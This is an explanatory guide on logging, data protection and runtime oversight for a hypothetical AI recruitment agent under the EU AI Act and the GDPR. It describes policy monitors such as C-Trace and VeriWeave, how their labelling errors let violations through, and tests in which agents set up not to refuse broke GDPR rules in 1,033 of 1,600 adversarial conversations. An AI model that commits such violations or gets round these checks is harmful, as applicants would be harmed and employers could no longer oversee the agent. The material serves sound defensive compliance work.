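### Comparing the agent's log with the tool's log

The agent's log can be wrong about what happened outside the agent, so software should compare it regularly with each tool's own log. This is reconciliation, which accountants do when they compare a company's books with its bank statement.

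Suppose the agent's log for March has 2,000 sent emails, and the email service's log has 2,004 from the agent's account. The software first matches entries by identifier, which pairs 1,990 and leaves 10 unmatched in the agent's log and 14 in the service's. It then compares recipients and times, which pairs another 10. These emails were sent properly but lost their identifiers on the way.

The remaining four messages appear only in the service's log. Three are duplicates from retries that the agent's software failed to log. The fourth went to an address that belongs to no applicant, so someone may be using the agent's account. No one could have detected this from the agent's log alone.

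An entry that appears only in the agent's log also needs attention, because the tool may never have received the request, or may have carried it out without logging it. For an email, a reply from the applicant might show that it was sent. The comparison should also cover content, because two entries with the same identifier can have different recipients.

The software checks that every record of delegation to the sub-agent has a matching trace from the scheduling vendor. Without this check, the recruitment agent's trace could look complete, with every number in order, even if all records of the sub-agent's actions were missing.

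### How many traces are complete

Suppose software links each of an application's 12 tool calls correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all 12 links work is 0.995^12, or about 94 per cent, so about 117 of the month's 2,000 applications lack a full record. A dashboard that reports "99.5 per cent of calls linked" would be correct, but its readers could easily miss these incomplete records.

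To bring the number down to 20 applications a month, each link would have to work about 99.92 per cent of the time.

Link failures are rarely independent. If 99.5 per cent of the 24,000 calls keep their link, about 120 lose it. Those 120 broken links would leave 10 traces incomplete if a logging fault broke every link in the same 10 applications, but 120 if each call belonged to a different application. The employer therefore needs to count incomplete traces as well as broken links, and reconciliation supplies both counts.

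When every step fails equally often, the numbers don't help to choose which to repair first. Perfecting any one of the 12 would reduce the incomplete traces from 117 to about 107. It makes more sense to start with the steps that matter most to applicants and are hardest to reconstruct:

1. Sending the email and writing the score, because they directly affect the applicant.
2. The handover to the sub-agent, because one lost link there can hide everything the sub-agent did.
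3. The CV parser, because its output may exist nowhere else.
4. Reading the requirements of the post, which the employer can look up again if it keeps old versions.

Measured failure rates can change this order. If the parser loses the identifier for one CV in twenty, it leaves 100 traces a month incomplete, and the vendor should probably fix that before fixing a score entry that fails twice a month.

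### Logs outside a company's control

Reconciling records requires access to the tool's log, which the AI Act does not guarantee. Articles 19(1) and 26(6) require providers and deployers of a high-risk system to keep its automatically generated logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke). The same limit applies when an authority asks a provider for access to the logs under Article 21(2).

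The Act does not define control, so who controls the logs depends a lot on who hosts the agent. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor controls the logs, and the employer controls the copies it has downloaded. The employer may also control logs it could download at any time, but that is open to argument. If the agent runs on the employer's servers, the vendor may have no logs unless the employer sends them.

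Neither the employer nor the vendor controls the email company's delivery records. Those records may not count as logs of the high-risk system, because a separate service generates them. Both companies could therefore comply with the duty to keep logs and still be unable to tell whether an applicant received her invitation.

The limit does not reduce the vendor's design duty. Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording relevant events, with no condition about control. On that wording, if a vendor sent work through a supplier that records nothing, the vendor's own software would still have to log what it sent and what came back.

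### What Article 25 requires of suppliers

Article 25(4) is the Act's main answer to this problem. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For the CV parser, that could mean:

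- **Information:** the parser's version and the kinds of file it handles badly
- **Capabilities:** returning the task identifier and a page count with every result
- **Technical access:** a test account and an export of the relevant log entries
- **Other assistance:** an engineer who answers questions during an investigation

The Act measures this help against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The vendor therefore has a good argument for identifiers, which software companies already use widely, but a weaker one for a full account of why a model produced its output.

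The employer is not a party to these agreements. Article 25(4) binds the agent vendor and its suppliers, so the employer depends on its own contract with the vendor. The vendor may in turn depend on the employer for the email service's logs, if only the employer has a contract under which to request them.

The duty does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the vendor builds an open-source PDF reader into its agent, the vendor needs no agreement with the volunteers who wrote the reader. The exemption reduces traceability little, because the vendor runs the reader itself and can add the identifiers. A company that sells access to the same reader as a hosted service under ordinary commercial terms would probably not be exempt.

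The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, even those with an open licence. A vendor that downloads such a model therefore seems to need a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the vendor exists. The Act does not specify whether the model's licence could serve as that agreement.

Article 25(2) covers a different situation, in which another company becomes the provider, for example by putting its own name on the recruitment agent. The initial provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. The amended list of help it owes includes documentation and access for testing but does not mention logs. The list is not exhaustive, so the new provider could argue that logs are part of the "necessary information", but a contract covering them is safer if the agent still runs on the initial provider's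 servers.

An exclusion frees the vendor of a general office agent from this duty, but it makes no sense for a recruitment agent, which was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. An employer that rebrands a recruitment agent should therefore still be entitled to the vendor's help. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in these cases, so the vendor can withhold some details.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the infringements that can lead to fines. The amendment refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that supplies only a component, so it is unclear whether the parser supplier could be fined if its parser is not an AI system.

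### Terms to ask for

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers, though not for the deployer's own contract. Nor is there an agreed American list. In January 2026, NIST was still asking what documentation or data from model developers would help companies that build agents on their models. A deployer can ask for the following in its contract with the agent vendor, and have the vendor obtain the same from its suppliers:

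- Every supplier stores the task identifier it receives and returns its own reference number.
- Each agent has its own account, and no supplier uses a shared one.
- The deployer can export the records of its own tasks in a documented format, daily for reconciliation and within two working days for an investigation.
- Each record includes a time zone and the version of the software that ran.
- Suppliers tell the vendor which further companies they use, and pass these terms on to them.
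- On request, a supplier preserves the records of a disputed task and lets an auditor or authority see them.
- The deployer receives a copy of its records when the contract ends.

Rao and colleagues cite two legal obstacles to sharing activity logs: the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its business customers to keep their information private. A supplier can therefore more easily grant a request for the identifier, time, version and result of the deployer's own calls than a request for its whole log. The contract should still specify which personal data the export contains and why the deployer needs them.

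### When a supplier refuses

A large email company is unlikely to change its standard terms for one employer. Solozobov concedes that shared tracing works only when every agent can produce the required records, and that nobody can force a closed commercial system to produce them. The employer and the agent vendor still have several options.

The vendor can record everything that passes between its system and the supplier's, including the exact request and reply and the time of each. These records don't show what happened inside the supplier's system, but they are often enough. The page check, for example, needs no access to the parser. The vendor can also send a test CV with known contents through the parser every morning and compare the result with the original.

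The vendor should record the refusal in its risk file, with the date, the missing records and the measures taken instead. From December 2027, a vendor cannot meet Article 25(4) if its supplier refuses any written agreement, even if the vendor records the refusal. It then has to replace the supplier or do without the component. An employer that learns of such a refusal should ask the vendor which it will do, and by when.

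If the supplier signs an agreement but won't share its log, the vendor can limit what the supplier's tool does. For example, the scheduling sub-agent could suggest three free hours but have no access to create an event. The recruitment agent would then book the interview through its own logged call to the calendar, and only the choice of the three hours would remain unexplained.

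## Storing logs: integrity, retention and personal data

Every company that holds part of the agent's record has to decide how long to keep it, who may read it, and how to show later that nobody has altered it. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs and leaves most of the rest to other laws and to the companies. Data protection law matters most, because a log of 2,000 job applications a month contains personal data about the applicants.

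### How long to keep the logs

From 2 December 2027, Article 19(1) will require the agent vendor to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the employer. Both provisions apply unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment did not change either provision. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text matches the 2024 wording that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes online.

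The Act does not specify when the six months begin, but the natural starting point is the date of each entry. On that reading, six months is too short for an employer that audits its agent every six months, because the oldest entries can be deleted before the auditor starts work. Suppose the CV parser's fault begins on 1 March 2028 and the vendor deletes every entry once it is six months old. When an auditor starts work on 15 September, everything before 15 March is gone, including the first use of the new parser and about 50 of the 600 affected applications.

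Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation they already hold under financial services law. The Act sets no separate retention period for these institutions. Financial records often have to be kept for years, so a bank that files its recruitment agent's log with those records could hold rejected applicants' CVs far longer than it needs to.

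Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, a much longer period than for logs. These documents describe a product and need little personal data, whereas ten years of the recruitment agent's logs would cover 240,000 applications. A vendor should avoid pasting real log extracts into its technical documentation as test evidence, because the ten-year period would then apply to them too.

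### What data protection law adds

The agent's log records personal data from every source the agent reads. One trace can contain a CV, a covering letter that attributes an employment gap to chemotherapy, and a former colleague's opinion of the applicant. The GDPR applies to all of this data, so an organisation may collect only what it needs, must use it for the purposes it has stated, and must delete it when it is no longer needed.

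These principles probably do not override the six-month minimum, even though Article 26(6) makes that minimum subject to data protection law. The GDPR sets no period of its own for logs, and a legal duty to keep an entry is a reason for keeping it. Under Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR, people have no right to erasure of data that an organisation needs to comply with such a duty. If a rejected applicant asks the employer in the third month to delete everything about her, the employer can keep the required logs until the six months are over, but the duty does not justify keeping another copy of her CV on an engineer's laptop.

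The vendor can avoid much of the conflict when it designs the log, because Article 12 does not require a log to contain a CV.

The legal duty to keep logs has not yet taken effect, and it will cover only the logs the Act requires. For anything else, the employer needs another legal basis, usually its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, completed its guidance on that basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. Under the guidelines, an organisation must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and establish that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The organisation should document this assessment before it starts, and the interest must be "present and effective". Keeping every CV for three years in case somebody finds a use for it does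 not meet that test, but finding wrongful rejections does, and page counts serve that purpose with little intrusion.

National authorities may also recommend retention periods. *Saxony-Anhalt regulator says recycle bin does not count as GDPR deletion* (Rijo, 2026) describes a German state regulator's model deletion schedule for small firms, which gives six months for job applicants' files. This equals the AI Act's minimum for logs, although the two periods may start on different dates. An employer that follows the schedule would find it hard to justify keeping complete CVs in a log for a year.

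The vendor may also want to use the log to train its next model, which is a new purpose. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had committed not to train models on private communications, after some had planned to use data that their agents extracted from private messages. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) describes such training as contrary to the GDPR. It adds that people who write to someone who uses an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. The statement concerns private messaging rather than recruitment mailboxes, but the man who receives a request for a reference is in much the same position.

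### The Spanish guidance on agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* on 18 February 2026. It was the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The guidance discusses two places where personal data accumulate: the agent's memory and its logs, which the AEPD calls "shadow memory".

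An agent's memory is information that the software saves and later gives back to the model. If the recruitment agent saves a note that applicants from one agency tend to exaggerate, the note can affect people who apply next month, whereas a log entry normally affects nobody until a person reads it. The AEPD recommends dividing memory by purpose, and where necessary by case and user, instead of letting an agent choose from one large store. It also recommends fixed deletion periods and the option to switch off lasting memory for risky sub-tasks. For the recruitment agent, the simplest arrangement is to clear the memory after each application and keep only the job requirements and the employer's instructions.

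A language model that serves several departments receives text from all of them, so its log can combine data that the company otherwise keeps apart. The AEPD advises organisations to record only the origin and type of each request in this log, and to store the content in a separate log for each use. In the recruitment example, the model company would keep a request number, a time and a version, and the agent vendor would keep the text.

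The AEPD guidance is less helpful on how much to record. It calls for logs of the information in all reasoning processes, including inputs and outputs, so that agents are traceable, but it also advises recording only what traceability and security require, to protect users from profiling. An engineer could cite the first passage to justify storing every CV in full, and a data protection officer could cite the second to object. The AEPD presents the document as an introduction, not a complete set of rules, so the employer has to decide item by item what to log and write down its reasons.

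### Recruiters in the log

The log also records the recruiters' work: when R-08 started each task, how long she spent on each held email and how often she overruled the agent. An employer needs these data to check for approvals made within four seconds. The AEPD warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance" and allow an employer to build profiles of its staff. It recommends replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates. Recruiters' right to a copy of their data may also cover the instructions they type.

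Telling workers about the agent, as Article 26(7) requires, may not be enough. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, and in some countries an employer needs the works council's agreement before it installs software that can monitor staff. An employer could sensibly report approval times for the whole team and let only the data protection officer look up who R-08 is, for a stated reason such as suspected misuse. If the employer has told recruiters that it uses the figures to check human oversight, it should not use them later in a pay review.

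### How a hash chain reveals changes

An applicant who disputes her rejection may suspect that somebody has edited the log. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Three consecutive entries for application 417 could look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
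| 417-34 | Model proposes a rejection | 2ad0 | 7c1e |
| 417-35 | Policy check allows it under rules 2 and 5 | 7c1e | b902 |
| 417-36 | Software sends the rejection | b902 | 4fd8 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 417-35 to read "held, then approved by R-08". Its hash changes to 15aa, but entry 417-36 still contains the old hash, b902. A program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

The culprit could also use a computer to quickly rewrite entry 417-36 and every later entry. The chain would then be consistent again, but its last hash would be different. Somebody else has to hold a copy of the original last hash to detect this. If the vendor sends it to the employer every evening, the employer can detect any later change to that day's entries. Without that copy, the vendor could rewrite the log or cut entries off the end, and the chain would still pass the check.

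A hash chain preserves whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. If the parser returned one page but reported two, the chain would preserve the wrong number. It also cannot reveal an event that the agent's software failed to log, such as a duplicate email. Comparing the log with the email service's records can reveal the missing email.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works, recommends recording each action, the reasoning behind it and the preceding observation in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can then check one entry without reading the whole log. Mostafavi claims this gives "incontrovertible mathematical proof of system behavior".

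If an independent party has held a hash chain's final hash since Monday evening, and nobody can find two texts with the same hash, then the log entries are the ones that existed that evening. This check would not detect a false entry that the vendor wrote at noon on Monday. The chain also does not make the model's recorded reasoning a more reliable explanation of its actions.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. It does not mention tampering, although Mostafavi also lists tamper-evident logging among its requirements, and vendors often make the same claim. A stronger legal reason to protect the recruitment agent's log is Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires appropriate security for personal data, including their integrity. A hash chain can help meet that requirement, as can a rule that no engineer may edit old entries.

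### AIREP and its limits

AIREP, an experimental protocol for recording individual decisions, makes more modest claims. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, divides the evidence into four kinds of record:

- **Decision:** what the controlling software decided, such as to release a rejection.
- **Control:** whether an instruction left the sender or reached the receiver.
- **Execution:** whether the software that received the instruction reports carrying it out, failing or suppressing it.
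- **Effect:** what somebody observed afterwards, and whether the observer was independent.

A record of one step never counts as evidence that the next step happened. For application 417, the policy check's approval does not prove that the email was sent. The control and execution records contain hashes of the authorised and executed actions, so a program can detect whether the email sent differs from the one approved. If a record is missing, the program reports it as missing instead of treating the step as successful.

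AIREP has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the record has the right structure and its hash matches, which an attacker can achieve with an invented chain. The middle level adds a digital signature from a key that the person checking the record accepts. At the highest, an independent witness has also signed the latest hash. Abak stresses that no level establishes that a report is true, because the holder of a valid key can sign a false one. Abak also states that AIREP "does not by itself establish compliance" with the AI Act, the NIST framework or any legal obligation.

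There is still little evidence that AIREP works. An outside developer's program for checking AIREP records agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. According to AIREP's evidence log, the other case differed because the expected result was wrong. Nobody has yet tested an outside program that writes records together with an outside program that checks them on the same version of the format. Abak reports no measurements of speed or storage growth and no independent security audit. Agent vendors can separate their records into the four kinds before the format matures.

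### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks it, which seems to rule out deletion under the GDPR. The vendor can avoid this by keeping personal content outside the chain. For each item of content x, such as an email, the software generates a long random number s, known as a salt, and calculates the hash c = H(s, x). The log entry contains c and the metadata m, such as the time and the version of the parser. The hash of entry n is then:

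h(n) = H(m(n), c(n), h(n−1))

The email and its salt are in a separate store. Neither is a direct input to h(n), so the vendor can delete both and the chain still passes every check.

Without the salt, anyone with a list of 2,000 applicants could hash each email address in a moment and look for a match in the log. Abak warns of this, and AIREP itself uses unsalted hashes and has no deletion function, so a vendor that adopts it has to keep guessable personal data out of the hashed material.

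European guidance on blockchains supports the same design. A blockchain is a hash chain with copies in many places, which makes deletion even harder. The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), final since 7 July, advise organisations to keep identifying data in ordinary systems and put only proofs such as keyed hashes in the chain, according to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026). PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* explains that encrypting the data in the chain and destroying the key is less secure, because somebody may eventually break the encryption.

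The remaining metadata can still identify someone. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes a condition requiring organisations to also erase outside data that would allow indirect identification. If the log shows a rejection at 09:14:07 and the recruiter's mailbox still contains an email sent at that second, anyone with access to both can find the applicant. The employer therefore has to delete the email too.

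### A storage plan for the recruitment agent

The plan below applies from December 2027. The periods beyond six months are design choices, not legal requirements.

| Material | Form | Who can read it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, rules applied, page counts, results | In full, under a random trace number | Vendor's engineers, auditor | After 12 months |
| Recruiters' names | Codes, with the key stored separately | Data protection officer | After 12 months |
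| Parser output, model's proposals and reasoning, web pages, emails as sent | Full encrypted copies outside the chain | Named investigators, with a record of each access | Six months after the last entry on the application |
| CVs and certificates | Reference and salted hash, with the original in the applicant database | Recruiters | With the application file, but no earlier than the copies above |
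| Health details irrelevant to the post | A marker in place of the text | Nobody | Before storage |
| Disputed applications and the audit sample | Full copies | Investigator or auditor | When the dispute or audit ends |

The audit sample lets the employer delete most full text after six months while keeping some complete files for the auditor. Each month, the software picks ten applications at random and preserves them. After six months, the auditor has 60 complete files out of 12,000, plus the page counts for all 12,000.

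Removing health details from the log can hide discrimination. If the agent marked an applicant down because of her chemotherapy, a log that leaves out the chemotherapy would not show the reason. The marker should show that the model received a health detail at that point, so that an investigator knows to open the original letter while it still exists. The filter will also miss some health details, and whoever finds one has to remove it by hand.

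Replacing names with codes does not make the log anonymous for the employer, which can look up the codes, but it may do so for the vendor's engineers. *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025) reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that pseudonymised data can cease to be personal for a recipient. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, take a similar approach. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou) explains that the answer depends on the means of identification each organisation is reasonably likely to use. Page counts under a random number could be anonymous for an engineer without the key, but a CV with the name removed rarely would be, because a list of past employers and dates usually points to one person.

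A contract may also end before the six months do. The vendor generally handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, in which case the GDPR requires the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires the vendor to keep it. Article 19 probably counts as such a law for the logs under the vendor's control. The contract should specify which records the vendor will keep and until when.

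When the period for application 417 ends, the deletion takes five steps:

1. The software finds the trace number and checks that no dispute or audit still needs the file.
2. It deletes the full copies, their salts and the record that links the applicant to the trace number.
3. It adds an entry to the end of the chain with the date, the items deleted and the reason.
4. It sends the deletion request to every company that holds a copy, and the employer clears its own exports and mailbox.
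5. It keeps the trace number on a list and repeats the deletion if anyone restores an old backup.

An auditor who checks the chain in mid-September can still see that the agent sent a rejection on 1 March after reading one page of a two-page CV. But the employer can no longer identify the applicant, so it cannot write to her or to the other 50 or so people affected in the first two weeks. To contact them, it would have had to detect the fault before the deletion date.

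## Checking actions before they take effect and involving a person

Even with a complete log, the employer would have seen the wrongful rejections only after the applicants had read them. To prevent a wrongful rejection, the employer needs a step that can stop an email after the model requests it and before it is sent. That step can be a policy check, a person's review, or a policy check that refers certain emails to a person.

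### How a policy check works

For the last step of application 417, a policy check would work like this:

1. The model proposes an action, in this case sending a rejection to the applicant's address.
2. The software that carries out tool calls pauses the request. It passes the request to the policy check, together with the agent's identity and a summary of the steps so far.
3. The check tests the request against each rule. One rule compares the recipient with the applicant's address, another looks for the AI notice, and a third compares the page counts.
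4. The check decides to allow, block or hold the action. If the rules give different results, the strictest one applies.
5. The software sends the email, refuses to send it, or puts it in a recruiter's queue.
6. The software records the proposal, the rules and the outcome.

An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never reject anyone on an incomplete CV", makes a bad email less likely but does not prevent one. The check has to be separate software that every tool call passes through. It should give the same answer for the same input, so that an auditor can rerun an old decision. If the check is down, emails should wait until it works again, and a held email should stay held until someone reviews it.

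### Why earlier steps matter

Suppose applicant 512 mentions in her covering letter that she needs a ground-floor interview room because of her chemotherapy. The agent is allowed to read the letter, because it has to arrange the interview, and to email her former employer for a reference. But if it reads the letter and then asks the employer how she coped with her treatment, it discloses health data to someone who does not need it.

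A check that looks at each step separately would allow both the read and the email that follows, because each is permitted. A filter that searches the email for medical words would catch "chemotherapy", but it could miss "how did she manage during her absence?" A check that takes account of earlier steps can use a simpler rule. Once the agent has read health details about an applicant, the software holds any email about her to anyone else until a recruiter has read it. The software sets a marker when the agent opens the letter and looks for that marker before each email, so it doesn't have to reread the whole trace.

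The rule also has a cost, because it holds harmless requests for references too.

### A formal model with a risk budget

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express this idea mathematically. They call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its path, and define each policy j as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner.
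- P_i is the path so far, consisting of i completed steps.
- s\* is the proposed next action, whose result nobody knows yet.
- Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened confidential files.

The function's value is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate policy j. Ordinary access control is a special case in which the value is always 0 or 1 and depends only on the agent and the type of action. It can block an agent from sending any email, but it cannot block only the emails sent after the agent has read particular data.

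The software combines the policies into one score for the step:

v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)

Suppose the reference request has an estimated 0.2 probability of breaking the health rule and 0.1 of breaking a rule about unusual recipients. The score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. This is the chance of at least one violation only if the two kinds of violation are independent. If every email that breaks the recipient rule also breaks the health rule, the true chance is 0.2.

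The organisation then sets a risk budget, B, and tries to get as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores at or below B. If B = 0.1, it accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks among those finishing at any moment.

Suppose 20 applications are about to finish. Eighteen score 0.002 each, one scores 0.03, and the reference request scores 0.28. The total is 0.036 + 0.03 + 0.28 = 0.346, well over the budget. The software holds the reference request, a recruiter deletes the question about the absence, and the new version scores 0.01. The total falls to 0.076, and all 20 tasks can finish. The model includes the value of completed tasks because blocking all 20 would also have kept the employer within its budget, but the agent would have done no useful work.

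Only the score of a task's last step counts towards the budget. This suits the recruitment agent, whose last step is sending the email. If an agent files a note after sending an email, its policies would have to make the note's score reflect any violation in the email.

The larger difficulty is finding the probabilities. A score of 0.28 should mean that about 28 of 100 such emails break a rule, and somebody has to judge many real traces to establish that. Kaptein and colleagues concede that not enough judged traces exist yet. They report no experiments, and their example product, made by Kyvvu, where two of them work, treats its scores as a rough measure of severity. For now, an employer can use yes-or-no rules instead of the budget. Kaptein and colleagues expect such rules to make up most policies anyway. They also recommend running a new rule in a mode that only flags actions before letting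 it stop any.

### GDPR duties as testable conditions

Some legal duties are precise enough for software to test at every step. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that does this for four principles of the GDPR. C-Trace classifies each event in a conversation, for example as a user's message, a tool call, a consent or an erasure request, and labels it with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. A policy file lists the permitted purposes, the data each purpose needs and the purpose of each tool.

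| GDPR principle | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A recorded consent for the same purpose comes first, unless the purpose rests on a legitimate interest | A marketing email to a customer who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | The policy file lists every purpose of the event | An export of customer data for analytics |
| Data minimisation | The tool call contains only data that its purposes need | A customer lookup that includes a date of birth |
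| Right to erasure | Nothing discloses a person's data after that person's erasure request | Reading out an address the customer has asked to have deleted |

The minimisation condition compares the data in a tool call with the data the task needs. If customer support needs an email and order number, and a tool call also contains a date of birth, the call fails the condition. C-Trace can then block the call, or remove the date of birth and test the call again. For consent, C-Trace accepts only a record from the application's own opt-in mechanism, so a customer's message saying "I already agreed yesterday" does not count.

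Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's service agent, a medical records agent and a bank's agent for registering new customers. All four used the model gpt-4o-mini, set up to carry out requests without refusing. In each case, the researchers ran 100 conversations per principle that tried to make the agent violate it, or 1,600 in total. Without a monitor, the agents committed the violation in 1,033 of them:

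| Agent | Main legal basis | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Consent | 100% | 59% | 90% | 50% |
| Airline | Consent | 68% | 49% | 89% | 32% |
| Medical records | Explicit consent | 50% | 73% | 85% | 40% |
| Bank | Legal obligation | 100% | 58% | 42% | 48% |

C-Trace stopped all 1,033 and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless conversations. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data, did well against excessive data collection in several tests but missed nearly all the consent violations, because it does not track what happened earlier in a conversation. A simple keyword filter blocked 98 per cent of the bank's ordinary conversations, since a bank legitimately needs identity numbers.

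The perfect result assumes perfect labels, and Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor then detects every violation by design. They therefore also tested it with labelling errors. When the monitor overlooked each kind of data 10 per cent of the time, it missed up to 12 per cent of violations, depending on the agent and the principle. When it wrongly added labels at the same rate, false alarms ranged from none for the banking agent to 16 per cent for the shopping agent. At an error rate of 50 per cent, it missed up to 60 per cent of violations, and false alarms reached 54 per cent. To get better results, an organisation should therefore improve the labelling before it refines the rules.

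Testing the conditions added negligible delay. It took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and no more than 3.6 microseconds for 95 per cent of events, whereas a call to a language model takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. These figures cover only the testing of conditions, so more sophisticated labelling would add to the delay.

The conditions are also only one reading of the GDPR. To check them, Kahani and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini, the model behind the four agents, judge the conversations using only the text of the GDPR articles. Its judgements matched their own test on 88 per cent of 251 violations, but on only 71 per cent of those about consent. C-Trace does not cover organisational duties such as impact assessments and breach notifications. The researchers have not tested it with many simultaneous users, and their results come from one model.

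For recruitment, data minimisation is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because employers seldom rely on consent to screen applicants. The policy file could allow an email to a referee to contain the applicant's name, the post and the dates of employment. C-Trace would catch the question about applicant 512's absence only if its labelling recognised the question as health data. The rule that holds such emails after the agent has read a health detail doesn't depend on the question being recognised.

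### Requiring evidence before the action

Most of these rules look for something wrong. A check can also refuse to let an action proceed until it has evidence that the conditions are right. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a system of this kind for company agents. Its logic has three parts:

- If any matching rule prohibits the action, the system blocks it, whatever the other rules allow.
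- If a rule calls for review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches at all, the action goes to a person.
- In all other cases, the system allows it.

Each rule lists the types of evidence it requires. For example, a change to live software might require an approved change ticket, which no number of weaker documents can replace. The system checks whether each item is current, comes from an authoritative source, has a valid signature and is free of contradictions. Some actions go to a person even when the evidence is complete, because someone has to take responsibility for them.

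The employer could require a record of matching page counts before any rejection email is sent. If a new version of the CV parser stopped reporting page counts, this requirement would hold the email. A rule that only blocks emails when the counts differ might let it through, because there would be no counts to compare.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 artificial cases. It gave the expected answer in 98.9 per cent of them and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed the action in 28.7 per cent of all cases. The researchers generated the cases and their correct answers from rules like those the system enforces, so the high score is unsurprising.

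A smaller test is more informative about the burden on reviewers. Two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80, but VeriWeave sent 30 of those to a reviewer. The paper reports a false-review rate of 20 per cent because it divides the 30 by all 150 cases. As a share of the 80 that should have been allowed, the rate is 37.5 per cent.

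Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, were given equivalent rules and also sent 30 acceptable cases to review. This suggests that the problem was overly cautious rules rather than VeriWeave's software. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the two people in all but four cases, where it sent one acceptable case and three prohibited ones to review. It allowed no prohibited actions, but 150 cases are too few to show that it never would. A model could help the employer find rules that are too strict while ordinary code still makes the final decision.

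### What Articles 14 and 26(2) require

Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

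Article 14(5) is more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislature required confirmation before action only in this case, so whether to require it for a recruitment agent depends on the risk.

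Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). A policy check outside the model fits this description much better than an instruction in its prompt.

Under Article 26(2), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to decide how to organise this. For the recruitment agent, each of the four needs its own evidence:

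- **Competence:** the recruiter knows what a payroll clerk does and which qualifications matter.
- **Training:** she has learned where this agent tends to fail, and the employer has a record of when.
- **Authority:** her account lets her reverse a rejection and stop the agent without asking a manager.
- **Support:** her working week includes time for reviews, and a colleague covers for her when she is away.

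IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart might show that the recruiter is responsible for the agent, but not that she has permission to stop it.

Official guidance on these duties is still limited. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's May draft covers only the classification of systems, with guidance on compliance to follow. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which says that human intervention in every decision of a system is often impossible or undesirable. It also warns that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance have to be.

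### Approval, live supervision and later review

A person can become involved before an action, while the agent is working, or after the event:

| | Approval before the action | Live supervision | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Releases or refuses a held action | Watches the running agent and can stop it | Examines a sample of finished work |
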